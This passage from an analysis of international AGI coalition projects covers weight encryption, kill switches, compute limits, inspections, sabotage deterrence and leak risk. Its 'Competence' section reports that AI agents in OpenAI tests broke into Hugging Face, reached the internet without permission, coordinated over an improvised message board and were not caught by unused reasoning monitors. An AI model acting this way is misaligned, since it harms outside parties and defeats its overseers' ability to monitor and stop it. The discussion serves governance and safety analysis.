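For six of nine, the project would replace the line with a curve that takes six points to determine:

y = key + a₁x + a₂x² + a₃x³ + a₄x⁴ + a₅x⁵

It would pick a₁ to a₅ at random and give each founder one point. Five founders who pooled their points would learn nothing about the key, and the project could lose three points and still recover the key.

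However, this rule does not match the votes. Of the 84 possible groups of six among the nine founders, 28 leave out the United States, so six allies could unlock the model against American wishes even though the United States could veto the same decision in a vote. Washington would almost certainly object. To address this, the project could encrypt the weights twice, with one key that only the United States held and another that any five of the other eight founders could rebuild.

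A harder problem is that ordinary chips can't train or run a model while its weights are encrypted. The company would therefore have a readable copy throughout training. After that, the six founders would have to decrypt the weights on any machines that were going to run the model. Whoever controlled those machines might be able to copy the weights, and the founders could not undo this by withdrawing their consent.

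Some chips can keep weights encrypted until they are inside the processor and release them only to approved software, which would make copying much harder. But the allies would have to trust the chip's maker, probably an American company that the US government could pressure, and a state that held the chips could spend months trying to break into them. Split keys would therefore work best for models in storage, such as one the members had finished but not yet agreed to use.

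#### Shut-off switches

Forethought would give the leaders of all founding members access to "kill switches" in the data centres. If any one of them could press the switch, each founder would have a veto over whether the model ran. New Zealand, with perhaps 0.2% of the equity, could stop a system that hospitals and armed forces in the other eight countries relied on. A hostile state could also try to stop the system by hacking or blackmailing any of the nine governments.

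MacAskill suspects that the United States would refuse. In another footnote in Forethought's newsletter, he offers a milder version, suggested by the researcher Lukas Finnveden, in which each founder owns part of the project's chips and can destroy only its own. Each country's threat would then be proportional to what it owns, but the allies could not destroy the American chips, which are the ones they would worry about.

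The philosopher Nick Bostrom (2025) describes a better switch in *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI*. Each participating country regularly sends the data centres a signed message, and the data centres keep running as long as enough messages arrive. If all eight allied founders took part and wanted any six of them to be able to stop the machines, the data centres would need three messages to continue. If five countries stopped sending, three messages would still arrive, but if six stopped, only two would, and the machines would shut down.

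Soldiers who seized a data centre could disable an ordinary off switch by cutting its cable. With this design, cutting the cable would shut the system down, because it would stop the permission messages the system needs to keep running. The soldiers could still replace or bypass the parts that check the messages, but that might take anything from days to months, so the allies would gain time to respond but not permanent control. An enemy could also shut the system down by blocking the messages, so the project would need several independent ways to send them.

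#### Where the data centres stand

If the United States seized the half of the project's computing power on its soil, the allies could seize the half on theirs, and each side would lose something. Bostrom makes a similar argument for companies, which could keep some data centres and model weights abroad to make a takeover at home less rewarding.

Splitting control between the United States and its allies works better for chips than for weights. If the United States obtained a readable copy of the weights, it could run the model on chips that American companies already own and would not need the allied half. An ally with a copy would have far fewer chips to run it on. The location of the chips therefore matters less than where the readable weights are and who guards them. Allied staff could work inside the American data centres, but they could do little more than raise the alarm if the US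 government sent in troops.

The three safeguards would make a secret or sudden takeover harder, but they would not stop a determined government. They would probably be most useful in smaller disputes, when the United States was tempted to bend the rules but did not want to break openly with its allies.

### Keeping governments out of the laboratory

Votes among nine governments also take time. Bostrom compares governing very fast AI development to running a military campaign, in which commanders must use judgment because nobody can write regulations quickly enough. If AI began to improve within days, a project that needed six governments to approve each step would either stop or ignore the rules.

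Leicht, who proposes a coalition without the United States, would keep governments away from technical work. The laboratory would be organised like a private company and led by a small group chosen mainly for their judgment about research. Each participating country would appoint a "project czar", a politician of roughly ministerial rank with a team of experts. The czars would handle all communication between the laboratory and their governments. They would warn the laboratory when it approached a limit on which a government would not compromise, and warn governments when they were hindering its work.

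This could be much faster than voting on everything, but Leicht gives no rule for settling disagreements between the czars and the laboratory or among the czars themselves. If every EU member, Canada and Australia each appointed one, there would be 29 czars. Governments normally control such a body through its money, but his plan requires them to commit most of it at the start so that nobody can pull out. This would protect the laboratory from a wavering government, but also from one with a good reason to object. The members would at least need a rule for replacing the leaders and a short list of decisions that required the leaders to consult them.

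The European Future AI Initiative also limits governments' role. The member states will own the laboratory but leave the research to its managers. The initiative's advisory committee, whose researchers and entrepreneurs serve in a personal capacity, will help write the rules for allocating public computing time, according to Libnanews. The consortium is supposed to be open to more states.

This structure suits a research laboratory whose mistakes do little harm, but it would need to change before the laboratory built anything very powerful. If the laboratory built a model that could find weaknesses in government computers, someone would have to make decisions that shareholders normally leave to management, such as whether to publish it. The seven governments would be wise to reserve that decision for themselves now, before they know which of them would benefit.

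### Buying shares instead

Under Bostrom's own proposal, "open global investment", ordinary companies would develop AGI, so no joint laboratory would be needed. The companies would operate under the laws of their home country, most likely the United States, and people, funds and governments worldwide could buy shares in them. The home government would promise not to nationalise the companies, impose special taxes on them or force foreigners to sell. There could be one dominant company or several competing ones. Bostrom thinks the present situation roughly approximates this model. He presents it as an option to compare with others, without great confidence that it is right.

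The shares could carry different numbers of votes. In his illustration, class A shares have one vote each, class B shares have 10 and class C shares have 1,000, while all three pay a share of the profit. Anyone could buy class A shares. Classes B and C might be reserved for citizens of countries that accept common rules on AI, with some class C shares going to the founders.

These numbers could leave most investors with almost no say. Suppose a company issues 900 class A shares, 90 class B and 10 class C, which carry totals of 900, 900 and 10,000 votes. The owners of class C would have 85% of the votes but, if every share earns the same profit, only 1% of the profit. Bostrom suggests that a single country might own up to 20% of the company. If all its shares were class A, it would have 1.7% of the votes.

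Bostrom argues that his model would still be fairer than an American government project. He uses the Gini coefficient, a measure of inequality that runs from 0, when everyone has the same amount, to almost 1, when one person has everything. Worldwide share ownership scores perhaps 0.90–0.92, compared with 0.96 for a project owned equally by all Americans and nobody else.

Bostrom doesn't apply this measure to a coalition. If each government shared its equity equally among its citizens, MacAskill's plan would score between about 0.6 and 0.85, depending on whether the last 23% went to the wider world or to a few rich investors. That is more equal than either of Bostrom's examples. But like his figures, this score describes only who would own the project, and ownership may bring very little control.

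Foreign shareholders would have other means of influence. Their governments could regulate AI products at home or seize a company's data centres on their territory. If the company's charter gave it a public mission, the shareholders could sue in American courts when it neglected that mission. But the United States would have more power than any of them. It can block foreign investments and force companies to put government orders first. Bostrom acknowledges that it might also restrict the sale of advanced AI abroad. A government that owned a fifth of Anthropic in June 2026 would have lost access to Claude Fable 5 like all other users, even though it kept its shares.

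Taxes would favour the United States too. A company usually pays most of its tax where it is based, so at the US federal rate of 21%, up to $21 billion of a $100 billion profit would go to the US Treasury before shareholders received anything. Bostrom counts this as a reason for other countries to prefer an intergovernmental project, and adds that such a project might seem more legitimate than a foreign company.

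The main advantages of Bostrom's model are speed and money. Company law already exists, private investors could provide most of the funds, and AI companies would be more willing to sell shares than to become contractors. He also expects rich and influential American shareholders to defend the company against their own government much better than foreign ministers could. But unless the states together held enough votes to direct the company, they would own part of it without controlling it. He thinks states need not choose between shares and a treaty, since governments could later use a treaty to strengthen the company's position. Allies could buy shares while they negotiated, but they would have less to bargain with if they put off the treaty until the company had succeeded.

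## Would the coalition have to stop everyone else from building it?

A coalition could compete with other developers to build advanced AI, or it could try to become the only developer allowed to build it. A competing project needs money, chips and researchers. An exclusive project also needs every other capable developer to stop, which requires inspectors, penalties and the cooperation of the countries where those developers work.

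The middle-power proposals are all for competing projects. Leicht's coalition could not ban frontier training in the United States, and it would need American chips while it tried to catch up. Even a ban on rival projects that applied only within member states would work only if the United States were a member, because the leading developers are American. In his note for Forethought, MacAskill argues that most of the gains from an international project come from limiting the leading country's power and from a monopoly on AGI, which would let the developers slow down.

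### One laboratory and a worldwide ban

In *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)*, Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis (2023) propose the strictest form of exclusivity. A treaty would set up one highly secure laboratory, and the signatories would ban all other training runs above a compute limit, which the paper suggests setting at 10²⁴ FLOP. National authorities would supervise training above a second, lower limit. Narrow systems, such as those that read medical scans or detect fraud, could continue as before.

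The laboratory would move slowly. Its researchers would first try to build models that they could prove safe and that were about as capable as GPT-4, the best model of 2023. If they succeeded, they would go on to more capable models, and if not, they would stop and wait for new evidence. The first products would be scientific tools for uses such as medical research. The computers would have no connection to the internet, and scientists who left could not do similar work elsewhere. The laboratory would be in a neutral country such as Singapore.

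Every country could join the ban and share the benefits, but far fewer would have access to the most sensitive research. Most members would therefore give up frontier AI in return for a promise of later benefits from the laboratory. *Taking control* (Miotti, 2025) adds an emergency system for halting training or withdrawing a model, which governments would test in regular drills.

A limit of 10²⁴ FLOP would be very strict today. Training Grok 4 took about 500 times as much computation, and the European Future AI Initiative would reach the limit in two and a half days if it used all its planned computing time on one model. The ban would therefore stop much of Europe's public programme as well as the American companies.

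Hausenloy and colleagues leave aside whether governments would agree to this. They imagine the United States and a few other countries passing national bans, which would later grow into a treaty. That first step looks unlikely, because in 2026 President Trump refused even to slow AI development.

### A higher limit, with rewards for staying below it

The limit in Forethought's draft treaty is a thousand times higher, at 10²⁷ FLOP, or about twice the compute used to train Grok 4. Members could train larger models outside the project only if the project approved and could check that they were not giving the model the ability to do much of the work of AI research. Outsiders would have to stay below the limit, among other conditions, to be in good standing, which would bring them access and a share of the profits. Other outsiders would lose AI-related trade. MacAskill wants outsiders to gain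 enough that they have little reason to steal the model or race against the project.

This bargain is weakest for China, the country the coalition most needs to persuade. The United States already restricts China's purchases of advanced chips, so China faces part of the penalty whether or not it complies. The draft also lets only members buy frontier chips, so if China complied without joining, it would give up its largest training runs and still be unable to buy the chips. An AI trade ban would be costly for the members too, because China makes much of the world's electronics, and more of those products will contain AI every year.

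### How inspectors would check

The most detailed inspection scheme comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American non-profit that wants to halt the development of superintelligence. Under the draft treaty by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, the checks would work like this:

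1. Within 120 days, each state declares every group of chips more powerful than 16 H100s, with its location and, where possible, serial numbers. It updates this register at least every 90 days.
2. The state moves these chips into a limited number of declared data centres that inspectors can reach quickly. It gives two weeks' notice before moving any chips again.
3. Before any training run above 10²² FLOP, the developer hands over its code, access to its data and an estimate of the total computation.
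4. American and Chinese inspectors at the site must both approve the run in writing.

The draft's 16-chip rule follows from its ban on training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP. Sixteen H100s, each performing 4 × 10¹⁴ useful FLOP per second, would need about five years to reach that limit, so inspectors can mostly ignore smaller groups of chips.

MAGIC relies more on cloud companies, which already measure their customers' usage. That would work for developers that rent their computers, but Google and Meta own theirs and would be reporting on themselves.

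Governments could begin inspecting data centres now, according to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), but visits take a lot of labour and show only what is happening at the time. A stricter regime, with continuous monitoring and destructive testing of sample chips, is not yet feasible. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) suggests additions such as live video tours directed by the auditor and requests to return chips at short notice, which a buyer who had secretly resold them would struggle to meet. These methods are meant for enforcing American export controls, so governments could try them out before a treaty depended on them.

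A hidden data centre would be harder to deal with than a declared one. About 79,000 H100s running for a year could perform 10²⁷ FLOP, and they would make up 0.5% of the roughly 16 million H100 equivalents that Epoch AI counted worldwide at the end of 2025. A register covering 99% of chips could therefore miss enough for two such runs. If the limit were 10²⁴ FLOP, 79 chips running for a year would be enough to reach it. Scher and colleagues want intelligence agencies to search for existing chips using sales records, electricity use and whistleblowers, because the danger depends on the number of chips that escape monitoring rather than their share of the total.

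An article from NIPP, an American defence-policy institute, rejects the whole approach, arguing that AI is a general-purpose technology that governments can't count and cap as they did missiles. This is a fair objection to limits on what AI can do or how people use it, but it is less convincing against limits on training, because large training runs still need thousands of chips that inspectors can count.

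### Why a limit ages

Better algorithms let developers train an equally capable model with less computation. Scher and colleagues use an estimate from 2024 that the amount needed falls threefold each year. After t years, the computation needed to match a model that takes 10²⁷ FLOP today would be:

10²⁷ ÷ 3ᵗ FLOP

The table applies this to both limits. It assumes that the chips run for a full year at the same speed as before.

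| Years from now | To match a 10²⁷ FLOP model of today | H100s needed | To match a 10²⁴ FLOP model of today | H100s needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0 × 10²⁷ | 79,000 | 1.0 × 10²⁴ | 79 |
| 1 | 3.3 × 10²⁶ | 26,000 | 3.3 × 10²³ | 26 |
| 2 | 1.1 × 10²⁶ | 8,800 | 1.1 × 10²³ | 9 |
| 3 | 3.7 × 10²⁵ | 2,900 | 3.7 × 10²² | 3 |
| 5 | 4.1 × 10²⁴ | 330 | 4.1 × 10²¹ | Less than 1 |

The threefold rate is uncertain. The 2024 study estimated that the requirement halves about every eight months, with a plausible range of 5 to 14 months. Over two years, that range would reduce 10²⁷ FLOP to between 3.6 × 10²⁵ and 3.0 × 10²⁶. Progress can also come in jumps. The study estimated that the transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the requirement about sevenfold, equal to nearly two years' progress.

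Continually lowering the limit to compensate, as Hausenloy and colleagues recommend and Forethought's draft allows, would require inspectors to watch ever smaller groups of chips. If the limit in MIRI's 16-chip rule fell as fast as the computing requirement, a single H100 would exceed it within three years. Inspectors might eventually have to watch ordinary computers too, but *How to Catch a GPU* (2026), which compares methods of tracking AI chips, leaves consumer graphics chips for further research.

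Scher and colleagues would therefore also ban research into better training methods. They think this is enforceable because only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the necessary skills, and governments could interview them and protect whistleblowers. They dislike restricting research but see no other way to keep the limit meaningful.

An exclusive project's own discoveries could also make the limit obsolete. Hausenloy and colleagues warn that if MAGIC found a way to get the same abilities from a smaller model, outsiders could use the method to make large models much stronger. MAGIC would have to keep such findings secret, even from some researchers in member countries.

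### A halt that builds nothing

Scher and colleagues propose that the United States and China lead the ban together and keep it in place until researchers know how to control superintelligence, which might take decades. A council of the two countries would oversee the agreement, and either could veto a decision. Other powerful states might join the council later.

They insist on worldwide enforcement because they expect smaller bans to fail quickly. They estimate that if only the United States paused, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If China paused too but nobody enforced the ban elsewhere, the next developer would probably catch up in a couple of years. A ban among American allies would therefore remove several of an exclusive project's competitors, but not the closest foreign one.

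| | MAGIC | MacAskill's project | MIRI's draft |
|---|---|---|---|
| Limit on training | 10²⁴ FLOP | 10²⁷ FLOP | 10²⁴ FLOP |
| Who may exceed it | The joint laboratory | The project, and others with its approval | Nobody, apart from approved uses such as medical technology |
| Who leads | Perhaps the United States and China | The United States, with eight allies | The United States and China |
| Pressure on outsiders | Export controls on chips | Loss of AI-related trade | Export controls, sanctions and, if these fail, disruption of their projects |

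A halt could later turn into a joint project. Scher and colleagues say possible conditions for lifting the restrictions include a globally monitored development project and a long record of making AI systems do what people intend. By then the members would have a register of chips, trained inspectors and a council in which rivals were used to making decisions together. MAGIC might begin in a similar way, since the proposal anticipates national bans before the laboratory.

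The change would still be difficult. The draft bars its parties from developing superintelligence by any means, so they would have to amend it. Either the United States or China could refuse, and each would worry about what the other might do with the results. After years of restrictions, many specialists would have moved to other work. The allies might also have less influence than under MacAskill's plan, because only the United States and China would start with seats on the council.

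Scher and colleagues admit that the political will for a halt does not exist. They also concede that a halt would cause the United States to lose its lead and might expose secrets to inspectors.

### How China might respond to a US-led club

China would probably keep developing its own models whatever the club demanded. The club might not alarm China at first. Mazarr, in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, an essay for the American research organisation RAND, writes that Chinese experts mostly see a gradual competition in which widespread use matters as much as having the best model. That view would be harder to maintain if the leading American companies joined one project, trained models three to ten times larger than they otherwise would, and asked China to stay below a limit. China has far fewer chips, so it would have good reason to focus on more efficient algorithms,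 which would also make the limit less effective over time.

Stealing the coalition's model would take China fewer resources than racing to build its own. An exclusive project would keep the world's best model in one organisation, so a spy would need to succeed only once, and with staff from nine countries, there would be many people to bribe or blackmail. Klaus Fuchs did great damage to the atomic partnership by spying from inside a much smaller group. But China would need enough chips to make wide use of a stolen model, and it would have to steal again when the project trained a better one.

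China could also pressure individual members. It is a large market for Dutch chipmaking machines, German cars and South Korean memory, and it processes most of the world's rare earths. Punishing a country that broke the rules is one of the plan's major decisions, so under the founders' test China could escape a penalty by winning over four of the nine on that one issue, without persuading any of them to leave.

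China could also ask to join. The draft treaty invites it to, and members can buy frontier chips and see more of what the project is doing. But the United States would still control ordinary decisions, including what to train, so China might prefer to build up the AI organisation it founded in July 2026 into a rival to the coalition. It could also join and continue some work in secret.

The coalition could try to make itself less threatening to other states. *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) suggests that a country with powerful AI should write respect for other states' sovereignty into the document that sets out how the model should behave. Forethought's plan includes a similar promise. However, training does not always make a model follow such a document, and no one yet has a reliable way to prove to a rival that a model does follow it.

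### Would rivals sabotage the project?

In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), the AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and the entrepreneur Alexandr Wang argued that major powers would threaten to disable a rival's project before it could build superintelligence. The paper calls this situation Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction.

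*AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (Hendrycks and Khoja, 2025) restates the argument and answers its critics. If only one state had superintelligence, it might invent weapons that overcame its rivals' nuclear forces, and those rivals couldn't rely on its promises. It might also lose control of the system, which would endanger its allies too. Frontier data centres are large, hot and hard to hide, so other states could interfere with them. They might begin by secretly sabotaging a training run, move on to open cyberattacks and, as a last resort, bomb the buildings. Knowing this, each state would avoid the most threatening projects and might eventually accept inspections.

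*AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) cites Allied sabotage of the German nuclear programme in the Second World War and American and Israeli cyberattacks on Iran's as precedents for covert action. Both targeted countries that were much weaker or already hostile, so they are poor evidence of what China would risk against the United States.

Mazarr thinks the threat is not credible because neither the United States nor China could destroy hundreds of AI facilities in the other's territory without nuclear weapons. He also thinks neither would know when to attack, because superintelligence would probably arrive through many small improvements. Each government would watch the other with growing suspicion, creating what he and two colleagues call a "hair-trigger balance of AI terror". AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) similarly argues that a rival's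 progress would be harder to observe than the theory assumes.

Hendrycks and Khoja reply that deterrence can work without an exact threshold. For example, no rival has tested how destructive a cyberattack on the American power grid would have to be before Washington retaliated. They do propose one limit, that states should not let AI systems do AI research entirely by themselves. They expect that going from there to superintelligence would take months or years, long enough for other states to react.

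Mazarr has the better argument about open attacks, but it doesn't apply as well to covert ones. A government could corrupt a training run without admitting responsibility or deciding that superintelligence was near. But *Against racing to AGI* (2025) warns that if projects became resistant to hacking and other covert sabotage, only the threat of missiles would be left.

MacAskill's coalition project would be harder to disable completely because half its computing power would be outside the United States, but a rival could attack a member with weaker defences. Bombing a data centre in Germany or the Netherlands could bring all of NATO into the conflict, so a rival would be more likely to choose a cyberattack. More people and governments might also leak information, which would make theft easier but might calm rivals who feared a secret breakthrough.

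Exclusivity would make the project more provocative. MacAskill wants the project to build superintelligence eventually while restricting AI outside the project that can automate AI research. To an excluded China, this would look like the bid for dominance that Hendrycks and his co-authors expect states to resist. A competing project a few months behind the frontier would be much less alarming. An exclusive project therefore has a stronger reason than a competing one to include China from the start.

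The two sides of this debate also give a coalition conflicting advice about how heavily to protect its data centres. Hendrycks and Khoja warn against protecting AI projects so heavily that rivals see it as an escalation. Mazarr recommends hiding, spreading out and defending them so that nobody gains from striking first, and he wants the United States and China to promise not to attack each other's AI. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) also puts resilience ahead of winning the race or slowing it. MacAskill proposes spreading out the data centres to restrain the United States, but China might not interpret this as restraint.

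### How Washington might respond to a coalition without it

The United States would have gentler and more effective tools against a middle-power project than sabotage. It could refuse to sell the chips or offer one member a better deal, as Leicht expects. American companies could outbid the project for researchers, and American intelligence agencies would almost certainly watch its progress. An open attack on data centres in allied countries is hard to imagine, but covert interference is a little easier to imagine if Washington believed the project was about to lose control of a dangerous system or let China steal one.

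The coalition's own behaviour would affect how far Washington went. Forethought lists several ways to put pressure on the United States, including threats by other democracies to cut corners on safety or sell model weights to China. A weak coalition would be foolish to make these threats, because they would give Washington a security reason to stop the project. MacAskill's suggestion that these democracies buy chips and promise to use them only in an international project is much safer, since the United States could respond by joining.

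A successful middle-power project would also make a later ban harder to negotiate. *The Closing Window* (2026) argues that restraint becomes more difficult as AI development spreads, because more governments have to agree and the United States and China can no longer assume that their allies will follow. A coalition that had spent $500 billion to reach the frontier would be reluctant to stop once it got there. It might accept a limit in return for a share of control, which Washington might offer to bring the project under common rules. The coalition's members would then have to decide whether they preferred a minority vote in an American-led project to a laboratory of their own.

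## Would it be safer than a project run by one firm or one state?

A coalition project looks more or less safe depending on what would happen without it. MacAskill's note for Forethought compares it with a project run by the US government alone, private firms under regulation, and a project led by the United Nations. He tentatively prefers the coalition to any other option he considers feasible. He worries about bureaucracy, poor decisions and the unfamiliarity of such an arrangement, and is unsure whether it would concentrate power more than well-regulated firms would.

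An earlier research note, Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024), tentatively concludes that merging Western developers into one project would do more harm than good, because it would concentrate power. Both judgements could be right, since a coalition could be safer than an American government project and still more dangerous than several well-regulated firms. The table combines considerations from both notes.

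| Who develops AGI | Main attraction | Main danger |
|---|---|---|
| Several regulated firms | Rivals can expose and resist one another | Competition tempts each firm to neglect safety |
| One state | Strong security and a clear chain of command | One government controls the technology |
| A coalition of states | Members can restrain one another | Slow decisions, more places for leaks and perhaps no rival |
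| A UN-led body | Widest representation, probably including China | Stalemate, and concessions to authoritarian governments |

### Abuse of power

MacAskill expects coalition members to insist on checks, because each would fear that another might use AGI to leave it powerless. He also thinks few leaders of democracies want to become dictators, so the median leader in a group is much less likely to want this than a single leader picked at random.

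Some invented numbers show how much difference this could make. Suppose each of nine leaders has an independent 10% chance of having such ambitions. A project run by one state then faces a 10% risk. Writing C(9, k) for the number of ways to pick k leaders out of nine, the chance that at least five of them have these ambitions is:

Σ C(9, k) × 0.1ᵏ × 0.9⁹⁻ᵏ for k = 5 to 9 ≈ 0.0009

That is less than one in a thousand, but the real risk would be higher. Authoritarian movements often gain ground in several countries at once, so the chances are not independent. The calculation also holds only if the five members have equal power. In MacAskill's plan, the United States could make ordinary decisions alone, so the risk for those decisions would stay at 10%.

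A merger would also remove the developers best able to catch an abuse. The 2024 note points out that rival firms have experts who might discover that a competitor's model secretly obeyed one person, and a commercial motive to expose it. Competition pushes firms to sell their best systems, which keeps the rest of the world from falling too far behind, whereas a monopoly could keep its best system to itself. Its founders could require it to license models to many companies and forbid it to lobby politicians or invest in the media. But a very powerful project could drop such rules more easily than a firm could escape its competitors.

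This objection applies less to a coalition than to a project working closely with the US government, which is the kind the 2024 note mostly discusses. Allied governments could replace some of the lost scrutiny if their experts had access to the training records and the finished weights.

Outside the project, however, a coalition would face less resistance than a single state. Forethought's *AGI and World Government* (2026) considers what would happen if AI improved so fast that the first project to build AGI could dominate everyone else. The project's governing board would probably have the final say over how the AI behaved, so it could become a world government in practice. Other countries might threaten war or withhold chipmaking equipment to stop a single state from doing this. They would have much less leverage against a project that already included the strongest democracies and the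 whole chip supply chain.

According to the same note, a private firm is the least likely to rule the world, because its home government can watch it and, if necessary, take it over. But company boards were never meant to control political power, and a chief executive with AGI might outwit or ignore the board. The note also predicts that the government would eventually step in, probably in haste and without allies.

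A coalition offers real protection compared with a single state if the allies can block the most dangerous decisions. The comparison with several firms depends on whether those firms would still be close in capability when AGI arrived. If a small lead quickly grew into a huge one, competition would end by itself, leaving one firm and its government in charge. The 2024 note suggests slowing the growth of that lead by making the leading firm sell its rivals the weights of models trained with a tenth as much effective compute as its best model.

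### Racing

A long lead would let a project slow down when safety required it, and Brundage adds that even competitors that ignored safety entirely could then fail to catch up. MacAskill thinks being able to pause for even a few months at a time during an intelligence explosion could be hugely valuable.

This works only if merging produces a long lead. Combining Western chips would speed up development, while bureaucracy and the loss of competing ideas would slow it. China might respond by merging its own developers, perhaps more efficiently, or by blockading Taiwan to cut off the chip supply. Scher and colleagues estimated that the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months if the United States paused. If a merger doubled that lead, the project could pause for six months and still be six months ahead. If China sped up just as much, the same pause would use up the lead.

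The project would also have to choose to pause. A government that accepts the case for racing, as *Against racing to AGI* defines it, has a strong reason to avoid any limit on its own development, including a voluntary one. Leaders who had justified a coalition as the way to beat China would find it awkward to stop just as they were winning. Under MacAskill's plan, the United States could decide most training questions alone, and President Trump has refused even to slow down.

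Members could reduce this problem by agreeing on a pause in advance. One proposal in Forethought's series would have the United States halt frontier development for one month once AI crossed set thresholds, while governments drafted treaties. It is unclear whether anyone could enforce such a pause. Still, if the founding treaty required one, a government that kept developing AI would have to break a public promise.

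Competition among firms can also improve safety. According to the 2024 note, firms may examine each other's systems, publish safety research to look responsible, and build safer products if customers can tell the difference. Regulation could also restrain all firms equally. In August 2026 OpenAI reported that it had paused some training and put its largest planned run on hold, despite close competition. This shows that a firm can slow down, although OpenAI did so only after a serious accident.

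A coalition without the United States could not build a long lead, so it would have almost no time to pause for safety. It would add another developer to the race, and Leicht expects each of its models to stay at the frontier for only about three months. Such a project might still be worth building for independence.

### Security

States can protect an AI project in ways that companies can't. *Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* (2025) cites a RAND report finding that, without government help, firms may be unable to stop a determined state from stealing model weights. Brundage says the current choice is between large, insecure data centres and small, secure ones. He wants governments to help build ones that are both large and secure, with agencies such as the US National Security Agency regularly trying to break in.

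A coalition would bring more of this expertise but also give more people access. Suppose that all nine of MacAskill's founders could read the weights, and that each had an independent 3% chance of a leak in any year. The chance of at least one leak would be:

1 − 0.97⁹ ≈ 0.24

That is a 24% chance of a leak each year, and about 56% over three years. If all 193 members of the United Nations had the same access and posed the same risk, a leak within a year would be almost certain.

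The members' risks would be linked, because they would probably use the same chips and software, and a single flaw could expose all of them at once. If each member's risk remained 3%, the total could range from 3%, if all the leaks happened together, to 27%, if no two members ever had a leak in the same year. But 3% may underestimate the risk for some members, because a spy would choose the weakest one and might use stolen passwords to reach the others.

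Access matters more than the number of members. If only two governments held readable weights, the same calculation would give about 6%. Splitting the key to encrypted weights would let all nine members share control without giving each a usable copy. Brundage also suggests dividing knowledge of the training methods among teams, so that one disloyal employee could not reveal everything. He concedes that this might make it too hard for outsiders to trust the project.

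If four private firms each had a 3% risk of a leak, the chance of at least one leak would be 11%. That chance would reach 24% only if each firm's risk were about 6.6%. Given RAND's finding, a risk that high is plausible for attacks by states, but nobody has measured it. Governments could also protect several firms without merging them, or require the firms to meet strict standards at their own expense.

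A single project would attract heavier attacks, and perhaps earlier ones. According to the 2024 note, a merger would therefore do more to protect weights from weaker thieves than from China, which would have the skill and a stronger motive to steal them. *Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* warns that a careless central project could harm national security more than the present arrangement does.

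### Competence

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The agents were working on difficult hacking exercises, and some of them searched other companies' computers for the answers. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes a series of missed chances to stop them.

In late May a team at OpenAI saw one agent using an improvised message board and others reaching the internet without permission. On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alert, but on-call staff let the test continue, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). In early July OpenAI rebuilt the software that the agents had been exploiting and resumed the tests. The people leading the repair did not know about the message board or how much the agents were communicating. On 11 July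 the agents entered Hugging Face's systems.

OpenAI had monitors that check a model's written reasoning for misbehaviour, but was not running them on these tests. It estimates that the current version of the monitors would have alerted the security team more than a day before the break-in. OpenAI's training may also have made the problem worse by sometimes rewarding models for getting round the rules.

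Hugging Face detected the intrusion itself and attributed it to an autonomous system of AI agents in its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July. OpenAI connected the attack to its own agents only on 20 July. This supports the case for keeping several independent organisations, since Hugging Face had the skill to investigate and no reason to keep quiet.

The OpenAI incident is strong evidence that a rich and experienced firm can test dangerous systems badly. Anthropic and Meta also disclosed that their models had hacked real systems during tests. Government bodies such as Britain's AI Security Institute test the hacking abilities of frontier models too, but none has run a frontier laboratory, so it is hard to say whether a government project would have done better.

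Some features of a coalition could have made the response worse. OpenAI now expects staff to pause the relevant activity after a severe alert unless they can show within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm. Nine governments could not vote that quickly, so a coalition would have to let its on-call engineers order the pause. Much of OpenAI's trouble came from one team not knowing what another had seen, and such gaps would be more likely if a coalition divided knowledge among teams to prevent leaks.

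MacAskill's project might hire OpenAI, and would then start with many of that company's people and habits. It could add inspectors from member states with the right to read the logs and stop a test. A national regulator could require a private firm to accept inspectors with the same powers, so this advantage does not require a joint project.

A treaty could also make a laboratory easier or harder for outsiders to investigate. OpenAI asked two research organisations, METR and Redwood Research, to examine only the events of 7–13 July, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). That period leaves out the warnings of May and June. Public authorities can go further, and Alabama's attorney general has sent OpenAI a subpoena. International organisations usually have immunity from national courts, so a laboratory set up as one could be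 harder to investigate than OpenAI unless its founders waived that immunity in the treaty.

Forethought uses Intelsat to answer the objection that groups of states can't build important technology. The example is fair, although a single American company managed the work. Forethought would similarly keep the allies out of most decisions, to avoid bureaucracy. But the United States and its contractor would then probably make the daily decisions about tests, the kind of decisions that went wrong at OpenAI. Allies could have a vote on releasing a model and still not be told about a break-in during testing.

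### Legitimacy

Brundage argues that superhuman AI could endanger everyone, so everyone should benefit from it and its developers should answer to all of humanity. A private firm answers mainly to its shareholders, and a national project answers mainly to one country's voters. Bostrom's plan for worldwide share ownership would spread the profits more widely, but *Open Global Investment comparisons and critique* presents it as a workable compromise for a transitional period, without claiming it is perfectly fair.

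A coalition would represent more people than the United States alone, but only a minority of the world. MacAskill's nine founders have about 760 million people, or roughly 9% of the world's population, compared with 4% for the United States. Leicht's project with the EU, Canada and Australia would cover about 6%. MacAskill defends his narrow choice of founders as perhaps the only feasible way to give countries other than the United States some control.

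*AGI and World Government* also argues on mathematical grounds that a coalition of democracies would capture most of the gain in the variety of moral views that comes from representing everyone rather than one ruler. Going from one ruler to a hundred million represented people is a increase of eight factors of ten, while going from hundreds of millions to all eight billion adds only about one more.

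That may be a reasonable measure of variety, since the billionth person probably adds fewer new views than the tenth, but it is a poor measure of who has a right to be consulted. More than seven billion people would have no vote on a technology that might govern them, and they have their own interests even if someone in the coalition shares their opinions.

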